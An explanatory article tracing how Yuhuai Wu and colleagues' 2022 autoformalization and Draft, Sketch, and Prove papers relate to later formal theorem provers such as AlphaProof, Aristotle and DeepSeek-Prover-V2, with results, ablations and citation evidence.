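# The influence of Yuhuai Wu's autoformalization research on later AI mathematics systems

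## What did Wu and his colleagues show in 2022?

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. In May 2022 Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, a researcher at Google and Stanford University, and six co-authors showed that large language models could already do some of this without being trained for it. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), they used the models to translate school competition problems into formal statements. About a quarter of the translations they checked by hand were exactly right. They then used the translations to help train a theorem-proving program, which proved more theorems than before. Programs that prove theorems in formal languages have since become far stronger, and several of them train on machine-translated problems. How much Wu's paper and a follow-up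 from the same year, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), influenced those programs depends partly on what the first paper did and what others had proposed before it.

### Proof assistants and the shortage of formal text

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. The user states a theorem, which becomes the first goal, then gives commands called tactics that reduce the goal to simpler ones until none remain. A small core, the kernel, checks the result against fixed logical rules, so a bug in a tactic cannot let an invalid proof through.

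Wu and his co-authors used the proof assistant Isabelle, while most later systems use another, Lean. The two rest on different logics and have different libraries of definitions and theorems, the Archive of Formal Proofs for Isabelle and Mathlib for Lean. Isabelle also has an unusually strong tool called Sledgehammer, which sends a goal and hundreds of possibly relevant facts to outside automatic provers. If they find a proof, Sledgehammer rebuilds it inside Isabelle.

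When a kernel accepts a proof, it shows only that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that whether this statement means the same as the original problem is a separate question. (The lead author is Eric Jiang, not Wu's co-author Albert Jiang.) A translation is faithful if it keeps the original meaning, and it can be well formed, and even provable, without being faithful.

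Formal mathematics is scarce because writing it is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. The Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest collections, came to only 180 megabytes in 2022. Wu and his colleagues calculated that even if Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had been trained on all of it, the archive would have made up less than 0.18% of the training data. Text pairing informal statements with their formal versions hardly existed. This scarcity was a problem for anyone building a neural theorem prover, a model that learns from examples to propose proof steps for a proof assistant to check.

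### Earlier proposals and experiments

Christian Szegedy, a Google researcher who later co-wrote the 2022 paper with Wu, had argued in 2020 for getting the missing data by translation. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2020) argued that learning to formalize human mathematics was a promising way for a machine to acquire general reasoning. In a draft of the same paper, Szegedy (2019) described a feedback loop in which a better prover can fill larger gaps in informal arguments, and a better translator gives the prover more statements to work on.

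But he doubted that direct translation would get the loop started. A program that wrote formal statements straight from text would need many worked translations to begin with. It would have trouble with assumptions that authors leave unstated, and it might end up training on its own mistakes. He instead proposed an indirect method, in which a model would map a page image of each informal statement to a point in a numerical space, while a prover explored true formal statements and looked for ones that mapped close to that point.

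Others had tried direct translation on a small scale. In *Exploration of neural machine translation in autoformalization of mathematics in Mizar*, Wang, Brown and colleagues (2020) took three neural network models that worked well between human languages and trained them to translate mathematical sentences into Mizar, an older formal language. Wu and colleagues credit this work but note that its supervised version relied on synthetic data, in which software had generated the "informal" sentences from Mizar itself. Szegedy's group also found progress hard. In a post on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute (2024) recalled a 2020 talk by Szegedy about the "brick walls" they were running into.

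In 2022, Wu and his colleagues translated mathematics directly from ordinary language into formal language. This had become practical because new large language models, trained on huge amounts of text and code, needed only a handful of example translations.

### Translating competition problems

Wu and colleagues used Codex and three sizes of Google's general language model PaLM without modifying them. They used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. Each example consisted of a problem in English, a line asking for an Isabelle version, and the Isabelle statement. For the first trials, they picked two examples at random and did no tuning. Competition problems usually ask a question, but a theorem has to assert something, so they added the answer to each question for the formal statement to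 assert.

Their best-known case is a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex produced a correct Isabelle theorem that declares f as a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, assumes the equation for all n, and concludes "False". Nothing in the English wording indicates that non-existence should be stated as a contradiction. PaLM's largest version produced the same structure but made errors in Isabelle's syntax.

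A much easier problem also surprised Wu and his colleagues. The problem was to find how many girls at a school are left over when they line up in rows of four, given that seven are left over in rows of eight. Codex and the largest PaLM model both formalized it as the statement that if n leaves remainder 7 on division by 8, it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. People who formalize mathematics have little interest in school exercises, so the models had probably seen few formal statements of this kind, if any. The two smaller PaLM models failed. The larger of these wrote an equation for the number of girls and wrongly concluded that there were three in total.

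To check whether the models had memorized these answers, Wu and his colleagues searched the web for several variants of the outputs and found nothing related. This was a fairly weak test, because they looked only at the first page of results. It is more reassuring that the Isabelle versions of these benchmark problems did not appear online until March 2022.

In the third case, Codex failed to correctly translate a problem about "a linear function" f with f(6) − f(2) = 12, which asked for f(12) − f(2). It wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle already had the school notion under that name. Wu and colleagues then added one more example to the prompt, a question about where a line crosses the x-axis, whose formal version spelled out f(x) = ax + b. With that example, Codex translated the original problem correctly, although the new example never used the phrase "linear function". For the larger experiments,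 the researchers therefore gave the model ten examples from a suitable area of mathematics.

Wu and his colleagues measured Codex's success rate by checking its translations of 150 random problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems for middle and high school students. They drew 50 problems each from algebra, number theory and intermediate algebra. They judged 38 translations (25.3%) perfect: 17 in number theory, 13 in algebra and 8 in intermediate algebra. The table shows their error counts for the three subjects combined, which add up to more than the 112 failures because one translation could have several kinds of error.

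| Kind of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between an informal concept and its formal definition | 46 | The output omits "smallest" from "the smallest four-digit positive integer that is divisible by 47" |
| Wrong use of functions | 35 | The output writes a newly defined operation Z as "a Z b", where Isabelle needs Z in front |
| Missing or inconsistent assumption | 26 | The output equates a speed with a distance, because it leaves out the time |
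| Incomplete or unclear prompt | 26 | The answer in the prompt breaks off in the middle of a fraction |
| Syntax or type error | 20 | A sum over whole numbers from 1 to 1024 becomes a sum over all real numbers between them, which Isabelle evaluates as 0 |
| Definition missing from Isabelle | 15 | The output drops the condition that two numbers are palindromes |
| Other | 9 | The output treats −3² as (−3)² |

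Mismatched definitions were the most common problem, accounting for 46 of the 112 failures, or about two fifths. Wu and colleagues attribute the majority of failures to this problem, which slightly overstates their own counts.

The figure of 38 may also be slightly too high. The appendix presents as perfect a translation of a problem about three people on a map, where the right answer is a walk of 5 units. The Isabelle version states that two distances add up to 5, but with the coordinates given they add up to about 34. An error like this does not change the general picture, but it shows how hard it is to judge whether a translation is faithful, even for specialists reading short statements.

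### Training a prover on the translations

In the second half of the paper, Wu and his colleagues used the translations for expert iteration, a training loop in which a prover attempts many problems and then trains on the proofs that pass the check. The loop needs formal statements but no proofs for them. In February 2022, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had shown in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that expert iteration could work well in Lean. They formalized 327 textbook and competition problems by hand for the purpose, and suggested that "informal to formal machine translation" might one day supply more. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, estimated that formalizing 300 problems in Isabelle would take 100 hours of human labor.

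Wu and colleagues replaced the human formalizers with Codex. Write M₀ for the starting prover, A for the set of translated statements and B for the existing stock of formal proofs. In round i the current prover, Mᵢ₋₁, searches for proofs of the statements in A, and Isabelle checks them. Call the successful proofs Sᵢ. The training set for the round is then

Aᵢ = (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ) ∪ B,

without duplicate problems. One pass of training on Aᵢ turns M₀ into the next prover, Mᵢ. Each round goes back to M₀ and trains it on a larger collection; it does not continue from the previous round's model.

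M₀ was Thor, a prover that Albert Jiang, Wu and others had introduced the same month. It combines Sledgehammer with a language model of 700 million parameters, which was small even then. The language model proposes most proof steps and calls Sledgehammer when it predicts that the tool can prove the current goal.

Codex translated 3,908 problems from the MATH training set, and 3,363 of the translations (86%) were well formed. Thor proved 782 of the well-formed translations (23.3%) in the first round, and the retrained prover M₁ proved 1,011 (30.1%) in the second.

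The 86% is far above the 25.3% that Wu and his colleagues had judged perfect in a sample from the same three subjects, so most of the statements in the loop were probably unfaithful. The loop could still work because a proof that Isabelle accepts is valid even when the statement doesn't match the original problem. In the table, the problem about multiples of 47 loses the word "smallest" and becomes a false claim that a certain number must be 1034. No prover can prove it, so it never becomes a training example. The palindrome problem in the table asks for two three-digit palindromes whose product is 436,995. Its formal version omits the palindrome condition but is still true, because only one pair of three-digit numbers has that product. A proof of it is therefore a good training example.

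A bad translation can also be proved trivially if its assumptions contradict each other, because any statement follows from a contradiction. One of the ten number theory examples in the prompt has this kind of defect, since it assumes that every integer lies between 0 and 121. The number of statements proved is therefore a poor guide to the number translated well.

Wu and his colleagues tested the provers on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-level problems formalized for several proof assistants and split evenly between validation and testing. Thor solved 29.9% of the test problems, M₁ solved 34.0%, and M₂, the prover after the second round, solved 35.2%. On the validation problems, the scores were 28.3%, 36.1% and 37.3%. M₂ solved 13 more of the 244 test problems than Thor did.

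In the abstract, Wu and colleagues describe an improvement from 29.6% to 35.2%. The lower figure is the previous best result, from OpenAI's Lean prover, not the score of the model they started with. The loop itself raised their model's score by 5.3 percentage points, while the final score beat the previous record by 5.6.

The 35.2% record needs qualifying, because the 29.6% it beat was OpenAI's score with a single attempt at each problem. With 64 attempts, the same prover reached 36.6%. Another Lean prover, from *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), reached 41.0% that May, also with 64 attempts. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues list both of these higher scores but decline to rank them against Isabelle results, because the two proof assistants differ in their tactics and amount of automation. Sledgehammer alone, for instance, solves 10.4% of the Isabelle test problems. The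 fair comparison is between M₂ and Thor, which shared a proof assistant and a basic design.

The published results include no control run for that comparison, such as the same two rounds on hand-written statements or on theorems already in the Isabelle library. The translated problems came from MATH, which also supplied more than half of miniF2F. Some of the gain may therefore reflect practice on problems that resembled the test, which hand-written statements would also have provided. Still, machine translation meant that nobody had to write 3,908 formal statements by hand.

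The scores are now only of historical interest. ByteDance's Seed-Prover has solved 243 of the 244 test problems, according to Jiang, Liang and colleagues.

### What remained out of reach

Wu and his colleagues translated only statements. Translating a proof is harder because written proofs skip steps that a formal proof must contain. The team also chose competition problems partly because Isabelle's libraries already define nearly all the concepts in these problems.

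Codex had more trouble with definitions in more advanced mathematics. When translating the theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact, it used the symbol for multiplying numbers where Isabelle needs a product of topological spaces. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point in place, but Codex left out the condition that the function maps the set to itself. It translated some other theorems correctly, including one stating that a closed path winds around a point a whole number of times.

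The method could not formalize entire theories. A theory introduces its own definitions, and the model could use a new definition only if its text fitted into the prompt. Language models at the time could typically take in a few thousand words. Wu and his colleagues thought that formalizing whole theories would require new research ideas, and mentioned continued training and models that look up stored text as possible directions.

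Codex did better in the opposite direction, informalization, which turns formal statements into ordinary language. An Isabelle expert selected 38 theorems, lemmas and definitions, mostly from university-level mathematics. Codex gave a reasonably coherent English version of 36 of them, and Wu and his colleagues considered 29 (76%) more or less correct. They applied a looser standard than in the hand check of 150 problems, reasoning that a human reader can supply obvious context and overlook small mistakes, so the 76% is not strictly comparable with the 25.3%. Given the difference, they proposed, but did not try, a way around the shortage of paired text, which was to translate existing formal libraries into English and use the resulting pairs to train a translator in the harder direction.

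A citation for the method, reuse of the method, or the involvement of the same people would be good evidence that this work influenced a later system. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because Szegedy had described the loop between translating and proving by 2019, and OpenAI's team had suggested machine translation as a source of statements three months before Wu's paper appeared.

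## Does AlphaProof build on the 2022 result?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean. In July 2024 it was the core of the first AI system to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It learned by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, nearly all machine-translated from mathematics written in ordinary language. Wu and his colleagues had tried the same idea on 3,908 problems in 2022. AlphaProof's developers cite the 2022 paper only as earlier work on translation, and they may have developed the training method independently.

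### Training on machine translations

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof in full in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Its core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, which takes the current state of a Lean proof and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program uses both to explore many possible proofs. The team first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Lean checked every attempt and the network trained on the ones that succeeded.

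AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A game always starts from the same position, so AlphaZero could generate all the practice it needed. A prover needs many different statements to practice on, and people had formalized far too few. The team therefore built a translator, which turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into the 80 million Lean statements. It produced many versions of each problem, and the team reran it whenever it improved. Translation took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), somewhat more than the 80,000 used for the main training.

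The translator was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, further trained for this task. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then supplied similar reasoning for the other translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples. Next, the translator made new attempts at problems that experts had already translated, and a version of AlphaProof with little computing power tried to prove each attempt equivalent to the expert's statement. Attempts that it proved equivalent were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This test could in principle accept an unfaithful translation of an easy problem, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent and AlphaProof could prove each one separately.

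About three Lean experts judged DeepMind's finished translator and found 60% of its translations correct on 50 Olympiad problems and 64% on 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Accuracy on the Olympiad problems ranged from 81.3% in algebra to 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Wu and his colleagues had worked on easier problems and found only a quarter of their translations perfect, but they had used a plain prompt. DeepMind's procedure also compared several attempts, checked their syntax and briefly tried to prove or disprove them.

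At these error rates, many of the 80 million statements must have been unfaithful translations. Hubert and colleagues argue that they were still useful, because a prover can train on any valid formal statement, even one that doesn't match the original problem. AlphaProof could also disprove false translations, which the 2022 loop could not use, and train on the disproofs.

A scheduling program limited the time AlphaProof spent on poor material. It dropped statements that AlphaProof had disproved and gave low priority to those that AlphaProof proved every time or never solved. A translation with contradictory assumptions is trivial to prove, so it would soon have received low priority.

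For the hardest problems, AlphaProof went through a second round of training aimed at a single problem. Guided by 791 example pairs, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem directly in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then ran the usual training loop on them.

Training on variants raised AlphaProof's score on a set of 258 past Olympiad problems without geometry from 43.7%, achieved with 12 TPU hours of search per problem, to 58.3%. On a set of Putnam problems, the score rose from 39.4% to 56.1%. The extra training used 500 TPU days per problem, a thousand times as much computing as the search. The 2022 loop has no corresponding stage, and this stage involves no translation from ordinary language.

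### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people translated the Olympiad problems into formal statements. Lean experts did this by hand, according to Hubert and colleagues, because the judges were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems. In a side experiment, the machine translator correctly formalized three of the five problems outside geometry, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

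Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 answers to each of these, and AlphaProof eliminated wrong ones by disproving them. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. AlphaProof then needed two to three days of training on variants of each problem to prove each of the three results. Human contestants have nine hours for the whole competition, and only five of them solved problem 6.

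A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also the translator's weakest subject, and one of these problems was so hard to formalize that the experts failed on the first day. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to all four solutions, for 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

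### How similar are the two loops?

The table compares AlphaProof's main training with the loop from 2022.

| Stage | Wu and colleagues | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Source problems | 3,908 school competition problems | About 1 million problems, plus about 3,500 that people had formalized |
| Translator | Codex, unmodified, with ten examples in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on about 70,000 examples |
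| Formal statements | 3,363 | About 80 million |
| Search | A model with 700 million parameters and Sledgehammer, in Isabelle | A model with 3 billion parameters and an AlphaZero-style search, in Lean |
| Training material from the loop | Successful proofs | Successful proofs and disproofs |
| What the model learns | Which step to try next | Which step to try next, and how many steps remain |
| Schedule | Two rounds, each starting again from the original prover | About 1 million training steps on a single, continually improving prover |

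AlphaProof and the 2022 work share the same outline, in which the model learns to imitate the steps of successful proofs and learns nothing from failed ones. AlphaProof's search, use of disproofs and estimate of the remaining steps are new, and it used more than 20,000 times as many statements.

### Evidence of a debt

Hubert and colleagues cite Wu's paper once, together with two other papers from 2022, as early examples of autoformalization with large language models. They write that their work "extends these research directions". They cite *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* for using informal proofs to guide formal ones, which AlphaProof's search does not do. Neither citation concerns the training loop. They cite no earlier work when explaining why they trained on machine translations and why unfaithful ones still helped.

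The AlphaProof paper ties its method more closely to a different paper by Wu. It calls training the translator on its own output "analogous to" STaR, a 2022 method in which a language model writes out its reasoning and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Wu was one of STaR's four authors. At least six of the AlphaProof paper's 80 references are to papers he co-wrote.

The personal links are weak. The two 2022 papers share no authors with the AlphaProof paper. Henryk Michalewski, one of AlphaProof's authors, wrote a 2021 paper on generating proof steps together with Szegedy and Markus Rabe, who have both co-written papers with Wu. Google DeepMind also thanked a Wenda Li, among dozens of others, for support and advice in its 2024 post. This may or may not be the Wenda Li who co-wrote both 2022 papers.

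The timing allows for independent development. Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, says the work began at the start of 2022, some months before Wu's paper appeared. But a project to apply AlphaZero's methods to Lean could have started without a translator. The translator that Hubert and colleagues describe uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so Wu's results had been public for well over a year when it took that form.

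AlphaProof also takes its search and its way of learning from experience from AlphaZero. Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, opened a discussion on the Lean forum titled *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). There, the mathematician Kim Morrison looked at the strange syntax of AlphaProof's proofs and compared the system to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean". Wieser confirmed in the discussion that the training statements were machine translations.

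OpenAI's February 2022 prover contributed both data and an example of expert iteration in Lean. DeepMind trained AlphaProof partly on the practice problems that Polu and colleagues had formalized by hand with help from students in the Xena Project, a Lean community.

Wu and his colleagues showed that a prover could improve by practising on machine translations even when most of them were wrong, which neither AlphaZero nor OpenAI's prover had shown. DeepMind's researchers knew of Wu's paper by the time they published, and several of its authors had worked for DeepMind's parent company. That makes some influence plausible, but the published record shows only that AlphaProof drew on a line of translation research in which the paper was an early step.

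The connection is easier to trace in DeepSeek-Prover, a 2024 open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers also translated a large collection of competition problems into Lean, searched for proofs and disproofs, and retrained the model on the proofs. They had trained their translator on a dataset made by Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik, three of Wu's co-authors on the 2022 paper, who used GPT-4 to turn formal statements into English. Wu's team had proposed this method in 2022 to address the shortage of paired formal and English text, but had not tried it. Hubert and colleagues cite DeepSeek's next prover and later work by Jiang's group among the research that AlphaProof's translator extends.

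### Results that depend less on translated training problems

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, other systems did better without formal statements. At the 2025 Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the same score, which was officially certified. In 2024, DeepMind had already tested, alongside AlphaProof, a system that reasoned in ordinary language.

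Formal provers remained competitive. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. The 2025 results therefore show that a system could reach this level without formal training, not that formal training had stopped working. This makes the 2022 loop look less essential to the progress that followed.

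AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind presented in May 2026, raises the same doubt within formal mathematics. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes proofs in Lean and revises them using Lean's error messages. The full version can also use AlphaProof to fill gaps, and it ranks partial proofs to decide which to develop further. The team ran it on Lean versions of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

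The team then tested simpler versions on those nine problems. Gemini and Lean alone solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. AlphaProof alone solved none. The version with only Gemini and Lean also solved none when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller Gemini models, which suggests that the strength of the general model mattered most.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaProof, which ran without the training on variants that had produced its Olympiad proofs. The simple version ran only on problems that the full version had already solved, so its success rate on all 353 is unknown. AlphaProof also made the simple version more efficient on two of the six problems for which the main results compare costs. Still, Tsoukalas and colleagues see "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops", in which general models work in repeated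 steps with tools such as Lean.

Aarhus University, where a Nexus co-author works, similarly says that the strongest current systems, both formal and informal, typically use general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of new results from an internal frontier model, with Lean formalizations.

Nexus still used autoformalization, but to pose questions. Gemini translated 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean, and the system proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers found to be new and correctly translated. Proving a mistranslated conjecture would leave the original question open, so the system first had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence.

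Two of the Erdős problems were unclear even before translation, because they referred to "density" without specifying which of several technical meanings was meant. Nexus solved both under one meaning. The wording was then amended to specify another, and Nexus solved the amended versions too.

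## How did outlines of proofs reach the companies building Lean provers?

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, published in October 2022, influenced later Lean provers more clearly than the paper on translating statements, which came out five months earlier. It turns whole proofs into formal outlines. Albert Jiang had the idea of using these outlines, and Wu and Guillaume Lample, then at Meta, directed the project. Two of the leading provers of 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, build on such outlines, and their developers cite the paper for the approach. At other companies, the evidence of influence is mostly that people there had worked with Wu or Jiang.

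### From a proof in words to a formal outline

In Jiang and colleagues' method, a language model turns an informal proof into a formal proof sketch, which states the intermediate claims but leaves their proofs open. Another program then fills in the steps that the written proof skipped. The idea of a formal proof sketch comes from a 2003 paper by Freek Wiedijk, but having a model write one from an informal proof was new.

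In the first stage, drafting, a person or a language model supplies an informal proof. The main model used was Minerva, which Google had trained on mathematical text. The draft can contain errors as long as it is useful for the next stage.

In the second stage, Codex turns the draft into a sketch in Isabelle. Its prompt contains the formal statement of the problem, which people had written beforehand, and three worked examples from a pool of 20 that the researchers wrote by hand. Isabelle checks the finished proof against the given statement, which avoids much of the trouble with unfaithful translations. If Codex mistranslates an intermediate claim, the worst result is a wasted attempt.

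In the third stage, an automated prover tries to fill every gap in the sketch. It runs 11 common Isabelle tactics for up to ten seconds each, then calls Sledgehammer. The attempt succeeds only if the prover fills all the gaps.

One of the paper's examples is the problem of showing that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for any real number a. The informal proof moves everything to one side, so that the goal becomes 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1, and then completes the square. The sketch makes this new inequality its main claim, c0, and supports it with five smaller claims:

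- c1: (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²
- c2: 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²
- c3: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28(5/28)²
- c4: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28(5/28)(5/28)
- c5: 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28

The sketch has seven gaps. The prover has to expand a square to fill the first, use the fact that a square is never negative for c2, and multiply by 28 for c3. The next two are arithmetic. Then c0 follows from c5 because 25/28 is less than 1, and rearranging c0 gives the original inequality. These steps are all routine algebra, and the one real idea, to look at the square of a − 5/28, was already in the informal proof.

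Jiang and colleagues print the proof with its gaps filled for another problem, the first from the first International Mathematical Olympiad in 1959, which asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is never reducible. The sketch states the two divisions of Euclid's algorithm, then that 7n + 1 and 1 have no common factor, and finally that the same holds for the original two numbers. The standard tactic `auto` proved the first three claims. The fourth needed a much longer command that combines a dozen facts. The method solved this problem with a draft from Minerva but not with the human proof, perhaps because the human proof left larger gaps.

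### How much each part contributed

The table gives the share of miniF2F test problems that each version solved. Each version had 100 attempts per problem, except the automated prover used on its own.

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Full method, human proofs | 39.3% |
| Full method, proofs by the largest Minerva model | 38.9% |
| Human proofs, but no comments in the sketches | 36.5% |
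| No informal proofs | 34.0% |
| Human proofs, but no automated prover | 30.3% |

The last three rows are ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes. The comments, which were Lample's idea, copy each sentence of the informal proof into the sketch, just above the matching formal lines. Leaving them out lowered the score by 2.8 percentage points. Without informal proofs, Codex had to write the sketch from the problem alone, and the score fell by 5.3 points. Without an automated prover, Codex had to write complete proofs, and the score fell by 9.0 points.

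Even without an informal proof, the method scored 13.1 points higher than the automated prover alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from breaking the problem into smaller claims rather than from the informal proof. The 100 attempts explain only part of the improvement, because with human proofs, seven attempts per problem were enough to solve 154 of the 488 problems, compared with about 95 for the automated prover alone.

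The weakest drafts, from Codex and the smallest Minerva model, still led to a score of 35.3%. That is about the same as the 35.2% scored by the prover that Wu and his colleagues had trained on machine translations, and here nobody trained a model. However, Codex was far larger than that prover.

When the researchers doubled the number of attempts to 200, Minerva's drafts led to 209 proofs and the human ones to 203. Each problem had only one human proof but 100 different Minerva drafts. Of 50 Minerva drafts that had led to a formal proof, 21 contained errors, and five of these did little more than restate the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases, the automated prover found the proof mostly without the draft's help. In the other eight, Codex left out or corrected the mistake when it wrote the sketch.

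### Did the models remember the answers?

Many miniF2F problems are old and famous, and their solutions are widely available online. In *More papers on autoformalization* on the Lean forum, Rute (2022) pointed out that the models' training data must have included some of them, and mentioned the 1959 problem in particular. If Minerva was reproducing memorized solutions, the method might do worse on new problems.

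Jiang agreed that the paper should discuss possible memorization, but thought it concerned Minerva more than Codex, since few Isabelle proofs of these problems existed. He also noted that Codex did "pretty bad" when it had to write full proofs by itself, so memory alone was not enough. Three days later he added that Codex's training data ended in June 2021, before the release of miniF2F. Minerva's developers had also reworded problems and changed the numbers in them, and had found no convincing sign of memorization. Wu said that Minerva had done well on new school exams from 2022.

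Rute was not persuaded about Minerva. He argued that its developers had tested it on problems outside its training data, and that such tests show little about problems in that data. He suggested trying the whole method on the 2022 Polish exam as a cleaner experiment.

Jiang's reply is convincing about the sketches, except on full proofs. Codex reached 30.3% that way, which is hardly bad, since Thor reached 29.9%. Rute's objection about the drafts stands, and the 38.9% may be too high for unfamiliar problems. The 39.3% is a safer estimate, because the model was given an informal proof and didn't need to remember one. A poster named Guillaume, presumably Lample, made a similar point. He granted that most of the test problems are on Google, but said the paper was mainly about using an informal proof where one exists.

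### Aristotle

*Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's gold-medal system, which proved five of the six Olympiad problems. One part of the system writes lemmas, smaller theorems that help prove the main one. The developers call *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* "an early implementation" of this strategy.

Like the 2022 method, Aristotle starts with an informal proof written by a language model. The model then rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. A search program tries to prove the lemmas first and then the target theorem.

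Harmonic added feedback at two points. If Lean rejects the translation of a lemma, the model receives the error message and tries again. If the search fails to prove the theorem, the model is told which lemmas now have proofs, keeps those, and writes new ones. The 2022 method tried each sketch only once and did not use the results of earlier attempts in later ones.

Harmonic also replaced the automated prover. Jiang and colleagues had used standard tactics and Sledgehammer, and hoped to use something stronger later, such as HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and Timothée Lacroix had helped develop at Meta. Aristotle uses a search of that type, and Harmonic's paper cites the Meta work for the search's structure. The search runs on a model with more than 200 billion parameters, which Aristotle also retrains on its own attempts while working on a problem.

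At the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Aristotle translated all the lemmas. As in 2022, formalization sometimes repaired a bad draft. In one informal proof for problem 4, the model confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle kept the main ideas and corrected the error while writing the formal proof.

*Aristotle* discusses *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* in its main text, among works that the developers say include "some of the most important antecedents we build on". The May 2022 paper appears only in a long list of further reading. Yet Aristotle's training resembles the loop in that paper, since Harmonic also trained its model on proofs of machine-translated statements. The developers cite a 2017 paper on expert iteration for this loop and nothing for the translator.

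Even so, Wu co-wrote at least seven of the 61 works in the reference list. One is the paper on AlphaGeometry, the DeepMind system whose approach Harmonic used for its separate geometry solver. That solver draws directly on Wu's research, but this influence is unrelated to autoformalization.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which appeared at about the same time, also breaks problems into lemmas and reuses the ones it has proved. Harmonic's researchers call this similarity "convergent evolution", meaning that the two teams arrived at the same design separately. That is plausible, but by 2025 the idea of proving a theorem through machine-written lemmas had been published for almost three years.

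### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In April 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) described using informal sketches to divide up a formal proof as "a classical approach". The first work it cites for this is *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*.

Their system starts by dividing the work the same way. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, works through the problem in ordinary language and then writes an outline in Lean, putting `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, after each claim. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, works on the gaps one at a time and can use the earlier claims as assumptions.

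Ren and colleagues changed the purpose of the outlines by using them as training material. They chose problems that the small prover could not solve in one piece but for which it had filled every gap in the outline. They joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the problem, which gave them several hundred examples of how to get from an informal plan to a complete formal proof. After training on these and other proofs, a single model with 671 billion parameters could do all three stages in a single output. They also used the individual claims from the outlines as extra practice problems.

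The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and 0 for any other. The model's proofs often didn't follow the claims in its plan, so early in this training the researchers penalized proofs that left out planned claims. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on long proofs.

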